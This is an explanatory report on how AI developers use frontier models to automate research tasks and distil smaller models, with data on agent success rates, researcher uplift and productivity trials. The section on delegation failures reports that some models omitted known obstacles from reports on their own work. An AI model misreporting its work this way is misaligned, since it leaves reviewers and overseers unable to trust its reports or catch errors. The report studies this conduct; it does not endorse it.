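# Using frontier AI models to speed up AI research and to train smaller models

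## What a developer can do with its strongest model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and sell access to them. They also use the models in-house. A model can do some of the coding and research needed to build its successor, and it can act as a teacher in training smaller models that cost less to run.

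The policy literature calls the first of these uses AI R&D automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's CSET, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up work on making AI systems more capable. This includes both an engineer accepting one line of suggested code and a system designing its own successor. Observers' opinions vary accordingly, with some thinking full automation is on its way and others seeing one more software tool.

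### How a company makes a model

Building a model takes two main stages, pre-training and then reinforcement learning (RL). In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, and the network predicts each next token (a word or part of one). After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. In RL, the model tries tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links a speed-up in 2024 to the labs' growing focus on RL and to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers can build several reasoning models on one pre-trained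 model. OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

Much of the work of developing a model comes before the final training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the steps: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

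Many of those tests are themselves training runs, so they use compute, or computing power, which developers measure in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Tiny tests may not always be enough, because a small trial could easily miss a change that helps more the larger the training run is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of such changes.

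Running a trained model, which is called inference, also costs money. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter the model uses, compared with about six in training. A model ten times as large therefore costs roughly ten times as much per token, and the company pays for every token. The total grows quickly when the model works all day. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Those figures are list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but they are a fair guide to the revenue the company gives up if it could have sold the same tokens to customers.

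### The worker and the teacher

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives an example. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

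The work described so far is engineering, which for Anthropic means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. The other half is research, which means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is much weaker at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

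The second use is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* uses the example of an animal photograph to explain why this helps. An ordinary training label for the photograph is a single word, "dog". A teacher might instead assign a 30% probability to dog, 20% to cat, 5% to cow and 0.5% to car. A student trained on these probabilities, which researchers call soft targets, also learns that dogs look a lot like cats and hardly at all like cars. A language model's soft targets are its probabilities for possible next tokens. A simpler method is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote.

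*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed how much distillation can do in an early test on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets as well reduced its errors to 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual safeguards against memorising its training examples. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a single value that made it choose 3 too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of 3 that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

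### One supply of inference, one loop

Speeding up research and training smaller models both require inference from a company's largest model, which is scarce. While a rack of chips runs agents that debug code, it isn't available to generate training text for a smaller model, serve customers or run experiments. Companies also reassign freed chips quickly. When OpenAI put security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing allocated to RL work on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

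A developer can do both before releasing a model publicly. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can start as soon as the model works. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the independent evaluator METR found that three unreleased models drove the recent productivity gains at Anthropic. Their training runs finished between July and October 2026. A company can also distil an unreleased model into a smaller one, so customers may get the smaller model first and may never get the larger one.

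Both uses also help build the next model. Agents write its code and run its trials. A good student can take over routine work from the big model, which frees chips for research, and text from a teacher can be used to train later models of any size. How much the current generation contributes to the next is harder to determine. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) relays what OpenAI's researchers reported about two releases. For GPT-6 Astra, in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and the models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started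 to work well after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections about who deserves credit, so they are weak evidence, though they describe a specific change between the two models.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but OpenAI and Anthropic define the term differently. OpenAI uses it to mean AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which is clearly under way. Anthropic uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which it says has not happened yet.

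### From model compression to research agents

Distillation is the older of the two practices. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could learn what a large group of models knew when Hinton and colleagues, then at Google, generalised the method in 2015 and named it distillation. They argued that a huge, slow model is acceptable during training but not in a service with many users. They tested the method on a speech recogniser close to the one in Android's voice search. Ten networks together classified 61.1% of the audio frames correctly, against 58.9% for one network alone, and a single distilled network reached 60.8%.

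A conference rejected the paper, Quanta Magazine reports, and its co-author Oriol Vinyals moved on to other topics. But models kept growing and became more expensive to run. Google introduced the language model BERT in 2018, and within a year other developers had distilled it into the smaller DistilBERT, which businesses and researchers widely adopted. In January 2025, a Berkeley laboratory used distillation to train a reasoning model, Sky-T1, for less than $450.

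Models became useful as research workers much later. Until about 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their code by hand. For the next two years they asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted them into an editor. Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs code itself, appeared in February 2025, when Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%.

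OpenAI also reports heavy use of agents for coding, though it gives no comparable percentage. Code for research and infrastructure is the largest category of its agents' output, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that the amount of code per active contributor is several times what it was before 2025. The company measures effort in agent-workdays, or eight hours of running time by one agent. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae reports that by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, a slightly different measure. An agent-workday does not measure how much the agent accomplished, and in October OpenAI's agents finished just under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

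Agents have also begun to run their own experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

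### Faster researchers, and a faster company

Numbers like these measure something other than the speed of AI development, so they don't show that development is now many times faster.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output. Ryan Greenblatt defines it with a thought experiment in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). Suppose everyone at the company could do everything X times faster, including meetings, but had to give up AI assistance. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent between that offer and its present situation. Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the whole company's rate of progress in AI capability, given the same compute. The compute condition matters because Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that compute is tripling every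 year, which would speed up progress even if nobody used an agent.

Uplift is normally larger than the resulting speedup in research, since a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't get four times as many chips. Most of the AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. If half of a project's calendar time is spent waiting for results, infinitely fast researchers would only double its pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speedup of the whole. People can also be the slow part, as at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once agents were producing so much of the code.

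In Greenblatt's rough model, if labour speeds up by a factor L and experiment compute grows by a factor C, research on better methods speeds up by about L^0.55 × C^0.45. If compute stays fixed, a labour uplift of 4 makes that research about 2.15 times as fast. But he estimates that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge, so the overall speedup is about 1.75. Kwa leaves out this adjustment for training runs and converts an uplift of 2.83 into a speedup of 1.77; including it would give a speedup closer to 1.5. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range an uplift of 4 could mean an overall speedup between 1.3 and 2.1.

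Anthropic's figures show the same gap, though less clearly. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports, while the company's benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR considered the self-ratings very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on Slack, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In Greenblatt's model, a true uplift of 12 would imply a speedup of about 3, which is the top of the range METR thought possible. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is therefore probably partly real and partly a result of staff overrating their tools.

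A company that wants to exploit its strongest model faces a series of decisions, many of which overlap. It first chooses which research work to hand to agents, then has to find out whether this speeds up its staff and whether it speeds up the company as a whole. If it distills the model into a smaller student, it must decide what the student should learn from, how large to make it and whether training it is worthwhile, and then check what the student has learned from the teacher besides skills. It also has to divide its chips among agents, students, experiments and customers. The strongest model may be one that nobody outside the company has examined, and the company must work out how to run it safely and when, if ever, to release it. After a release, rivals can query the model and train their own students on its answers, so the company has to decide how far to try to stop them.

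## Choosing which research work to hand to AI agents

AI research is too large a job to hand to an agent, so a company first has to break it into tasks. Standard job descriptions don't help much. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of roughly 1,000 occupations, lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which Epoch AI considers too vague to track. Three of its researchers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, therefore wrote a taxonomy for AI research alone, which Envisioning dates to June 2026. Its six phases are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

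OpenAI used these phases in September to classify the output of its coding agents. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. These counts show where researchers use agents, but OpenAI had to judge individual tasks to learn whether the agents do the work well.

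### How often agents finish a task

The September report sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and an AI agent classified each one as a success or failure. OpenAI kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This keeps guesses out of the data, but tasks with a clear outcome, such as a passing or failing test, probably also suit agents, so the success rate on vaguer work could well be lower.

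In that report, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their help could be anything from a one-line correction to a new plan.

In the November update, OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

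Better models may not explain all of this. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI had also noticed its researchers handing over more high-level work. If the tasks in each time band were getting harder, the figures would understate how much the models improved. Giving old and new models the same set of tasks would separate model improvement from changes in the task mix. The distinction may matter little to a research manager, since the work gets done either way, but it matters for extrapolating the trend.

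A success rate near 50% is also far from reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that for agents to finish a task 80% of the time, it can be no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon release. The OpenAI figure would be lower if he hadn't allowed for ambiguous requests and broken tools. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate (usually 50%, here 80%). Naam finds that estimates based on this benchmark measure are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

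Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the system might be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. A company deciding what to delegate should therefore rely on its own logs more than on a published time horizon.

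Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks from Anthropic staff reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The judge was another Claude model, and Anthropic's tasks and categories differ from OpenAI's, so the 76% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

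### The six phases, from most to least delegated

The success rates below come from OpenAI's November data, and all are for agents working alone.

| Phase | What it covers | What agents do at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Very little; people set priorities |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Help develop some ideas; people still supply most of the central ones |
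| Build | Code and datasets | Research infrastructure 43%; training and evaluation environments 29%; inference and serving code 25% |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Monitoring runs 79%; launching runs 35% |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 58% |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 69% |

Monitoring training runs is the easiest work to hand to an agent. Someone has to watch a run for hours or days, most of the time nothing happens, and the warning signs are fairly well known. Agents are less than half as reliable at launching runs as at monitoring them, presumably because they have to get every setting right before the run starts.

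Agents also answer technical questions, succeeding 72% of the time, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This has changed how OpenAI's staff get help. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for the drop.

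AI agents have middling success rates at both analysis and communication, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A bad status update wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a bad analysis of an experiment can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks. A company could therefore reasonably delegate status updates at a 69% success rate and still check analyses even if their success rate were much higher.

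Agents produce the most in building work, although they finish fewer than half of these tasks unaided. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. That figure counts the lines that reach production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, however often an engineer redirected the work. The 25% success rate on OpenAI's serving code counts only whole tasks finished without help, so an agent could write nearly every line of a program and still usually fail by that measure.

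Agents do best in this phase when a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

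Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Production code that good engineers have already tuned has far less. Comparing the models with each other and with the person is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

Some gains of this kind do show up in production. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, which used Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scored each version automatically and built on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that a faster piece of matrix-multiplication code cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI has since reported a 20% cut in its serving costs. In April 2026 Claude shipped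 more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of API errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that the work would have taken a person four years, though probably no one would have spent that long on it.

A low success rate matters less for this sort of work. If an agent fails to speed up a company's serving system three times out of four, a benchmark rejects the three failed versions, and the one that works saves money on every token the company serves.

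Design is harder to score, so the evidence comes mostly from researchers' memories. For example, they recall that people supplied most of the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Codex helped with some for the second model. OpenAI's researchers mostly believe they are still better than AI at judging which ideas are worth trying. One pre-training researcher agreed but had no confidence that this advantage would last, which Infobae also reports.

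Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgement. Its researchers took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a person investigating a problem, such as a crashing training run, had taken a detour. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. A separate Claude with access to the session's outcome then judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

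But the test used moments when the person was already known to have chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the person's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model made every such decision, with win rates of 64% against weak choices and 20% against strong ones, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time only if the researcher's own choice was weak at more than about two-thirds of the steps. Few researchers probably choose badly that often. The results better support asking an agent for a second opinion when an investigation has stalled.

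These next steps are also small decisions within a project that somebody has already chosen. People at both companies still decide which projects to start. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and none of the tasks in the estimate ran with full autonomy. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

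### Whether a task is worth handing over

A success rate becomes useful once the company knows what a failure costs. Take a task that would occupy a researcher for three hours, or 180 minutes. Handing it to an agent takes 35 minutes of the researcher's time, for writing the brief and reviewing the result. If the agent succeeds, the researcher saves the 180 minutes. If it fails, the researcher does the task by hand and has lost the 35. With a success rate of p, the average saving is:

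180 × p − 35 minutes

At a 46% success rate, OpenAI's October figure for tasks of this length, delegating saves the researcher an expected 48 minutes. The expected saving is only 10 minutes at the 25% rate for serving code, and 107 minutes at the 79% rate for monitoring. The researcher breaks even at a success rate of about 19%, so by this arithmetic almost everything in the table is worth delegating.

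This assumes that the review catches every failure. Suppose instead that it misses one in ten, and that each miss takes eight hours more to fix than a failure caught at once, because somebody builds on the wrong result and then has to trace the resulting problems back to it. At 46% success, 54% of attempts fail and the review misses the failure in 5.4% of attempts, which adds an average of 26 minutes per task.

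| Success rate | Saving if review catches every failure | Saving if one failure in ten slips through |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 minutes | −26 minutes |
| 46% | 48 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 79% | 107 minutes | 97 minutes |

Delegating the serving code now loses time, while the result for monitoring hardly changes. The numbers for missed errors are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. An unreliable agent gives the reviewer more failures to miss and fewer successes to make up for the misses. At 46%, delegation stops saving time once a missed error wastes about 15 hours, and a flaw that gets into a large training run could easily waste more than that.

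The same arithmetic can help decide how carefully to review. If another 10 minutes of checking caught half of the missed errors, it would save 18 minutes per task at 25% success, 13 at 46% and 5 at 79%. The extra check therefore saves more time than it takes on the two less reliable kinds of work, but not on monitoring. Even with the extra check, delegating the serving code would still lose 18 minutes per task. An automatic test would help more there, because it could reject most of the failures before a person looked at them.

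The example leaves out the considerable cost of running the agent. It also treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a researcher can often reuse part of it, and ignores work that nobody would otherwise have done. If a researcher would never have found three hours for a clean-up job, a successful agent adds something new instead of saving 180 minutes, and a failed attempt takes only the 35 minutes.

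### How delegation goes wrong

The failures that waste the most effort are in work that looks successful. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The agent's own summary is also unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This affects the miss rate in the example, because a reviewer who reads only the report will miss more mistakes than one who reruns the experiment. That difference may grow with newer models, even as they finish more tasks.

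One error can spread to other work, as it did in OpenAI's mathematics research. On October 6, 2026, the company released a large set of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Mathematicians have proof checkers, and OpenAI's release gave them a public record to examine. There is no similar checker for a wrong conclusion about why one training method beat another, and that conclusion may stay in an internal document for months while other people design experiments around it.

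Poor code causes problems that take longer to appear. Researchers at OpenAI complained of "AI slop", which they have to review closely before scaling anything up. At Anthropic, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree. Good code has to be clear enough for another engineer to understand and build on, and a task-success classifier would not necessarily detect whether it is. An agent's code may pass every test today and still be hard for a colleague to work with months later.

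Another problem is weak research judgement, which OpenAI's staff see in how agents plan experiments and judge the quality of data and scientific writing. An agent can perfectly carry out a pointless experiment. The company then pays for the compute and the review and learns very little, but still counts the task as completed in its success statistics. Anthropic has a related problem, because staff working with capable models now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

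Somebody has to check even good output. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few people at OpenAI were comfortable running many agents while most used them sparingly. iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% were running at least 16. If each of those 16 agents needed the 35 minutes from the example, one round of briefing and review would take more than nine hours. Some of the 16 may be subagents reporting to other agents, since OpenAI's September count included subagents. Researchers probably spend much less than 35 minutes on each of the rest.

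The time people spend briefing and reviewing agents limits how much better agents can help. Suppose a researcher spends an eight-hour day briefing and reviewing three-hour tasks, and drops the ones that fail. At a 46% success rate, the day would yield about 19 hours' worth of finished work, or 2.4 times what the researcher could do alone. A perfect agent would raise the multiple only to 5.1, because each task would still take 35 minutes of human time. To exceed that, the company would have to make review faster.

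Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers began merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes before they merge. In the company's retrospective test, this kind of review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. The reviewer is useful, but it would have failed to catch most of them, and it may share some blind spots with the Claude that wrote the code. Because the test looked at past incidents, it can't show how often they share blind spots now that Claude writes most of the code.

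## Measuring how much faster people work

To measure how much more its researchers get done in a week with AI, a company has to compare what they produce with what the same people would have produced without it, which nobody observes. Its agents' task completion rate doesn't measure this. Estimates of "uplift" for Anthropic's staff in 2026 range from about 1.5 times to about 12 times, partly because better models arrived during the year and partly because people use the word for several different things.

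Suppose an agent takes an hour to build a data dashboard that would have taken a researcher two working days. The task is done 16 times as fast, but the project has hardly progressed, because the dashboard only helps a little and the researcher would never have built it by hand. METR therefore separates speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person delivers). Researcher uplift, as defined earlier, measures value. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt distinguishes further measures, including the share of work that AI does and the number of extra staff who would be as useful as the AI. He considers ten times as many people much less useful than the same people working ten times as fast.

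### Randomised trials

A randomised trial doesn't rely on anyone's guess about what would have happened without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long they took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

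The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are long obsolete, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap of roughly 40 percentage points between the speedup they perceived and the measured result still matters, because METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%), which are speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

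METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. One avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

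A made-up example shows how much this could hide. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 2.8. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures no speedup. (The developer might never have done those two tasks by hand, in which case 2.8 overstates the gain in value.)

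An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. It estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can pick out the tasks that gain most, leaving those tasks out lowers the estimate. METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound, though it also thinks only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out, which limits the error.

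Even the time records became less reliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, and it is hard to say how long a task took when the developer spent most of that time on something else. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the tasks where AI was allowed and those where it wasn't didn't always produce the same thing.

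METR is considering several new designs. Short, intensive experiments with better pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Assigning people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI would stop them from withholding tasks, but it would give more of them a reason to refuse to take part and would need more participants for the same precision. A company would also lose a lot of output. If the true uplift is 2.5, each researcher working without AI would produce 60% less than normal during the trial.

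### Surveys

Asking people is much cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, including how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these questions ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 2, while the median answer for speed was a factor of 3.

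The gain in speed can easily be twice the gain in value. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on the same work as before, at the same pace, and 10 hours directing agents through jobs that would have taken 90 hours by hand. All of this would take 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is working 3 times as fast. But if the agents' work is worth only as much as 30 hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the week produces 60 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, or 1.5 times as much as before.

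Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply.

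The respondents' memories are another reason for doubt. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, midway through the trial in which AI slowed developers down. Both findings could be right, since the survey covered a wider range of people and work, but it would be unwise to take the 1.3 at face value.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In a March 2026 Slack poll of about 130 people, the median self-reported uplift was 4. By autumn, staff using the strongest internal model reported an average uplift of 12, about twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reported that METR gave these quick polls little weight.

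METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. This error was serious because the surveys in the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards each covered fewer than 20 people, so a single answer made up more than 5% of the total. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence.

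Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the true uplift was about 1.55x rather than fourfold, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Anthropic hadn't published the question it asked staff or how long they spent on it, so they might have been estimating how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which is a question about speed. Greenblatt also believed that employees who had thought about the subject in some detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5x than 4x.

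Greenblatt found another problem in Anthropic's reasoning. The company had estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Taken literally, that means an uplift of 40, whereas under Redwood Research's model it would take only about 5.3. Greenblatt suspected that the poll mostly reflected general impressions. If he believed the true uplift was 4, he would shorten his median forecast for an AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

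Greenblatt's estimate now looks low. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR has since put Anthropic's acceleration at around 2 times, most of it probably due to AI. In Greenblatt's model, that much acceleration would require an uplift of about 4 by October. Stronger models had come out since he wrote, but they would have had to raise uplift from 1.55 to 4 in about six months. More likely, his starting figure was too low, METR's figure is too high, or both.

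### Code output

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to estimate the researcher uplift this implies. The note is one researcher's opinion. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

The calculation treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

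Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is the value of the research, C the amount of code, N the amount of other work, and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when he asked them. If code output rises by a factor M and other work doesn't change, uplift is:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work is 1. Economists use σ to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is low, the two are complements, like left and right shoes, and extra code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it. When σ is high, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Nobody knows the right value for AI research.

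The general version brings in g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The case of σ = 2 is easy to check by hand. The first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second M = g²/U. For M to equal 8, g must be about 4.83, which makes U about 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are similar:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
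|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because researchers shift their time. If the two are complements, researchers spend less time on code as coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous speedup per hour, which frees many hours for everything else. If they are substitutes, researchers put most of their time into coding, and a modest speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e², or 7.39, the multiple at which small changes in the elasticity of substitution, σ, make no difference when σ is near 1.

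The choice of β, the coding share, matters far more. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.87 when β is 0.3 and 4.29 when it is 0.7. A company using this method should measure how its researchers divided their time before they had agents.

A bigger concern is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines for a task when they had AI. For the ten developers with usable data, the ratio of lines written with AI to lines written without it was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1.

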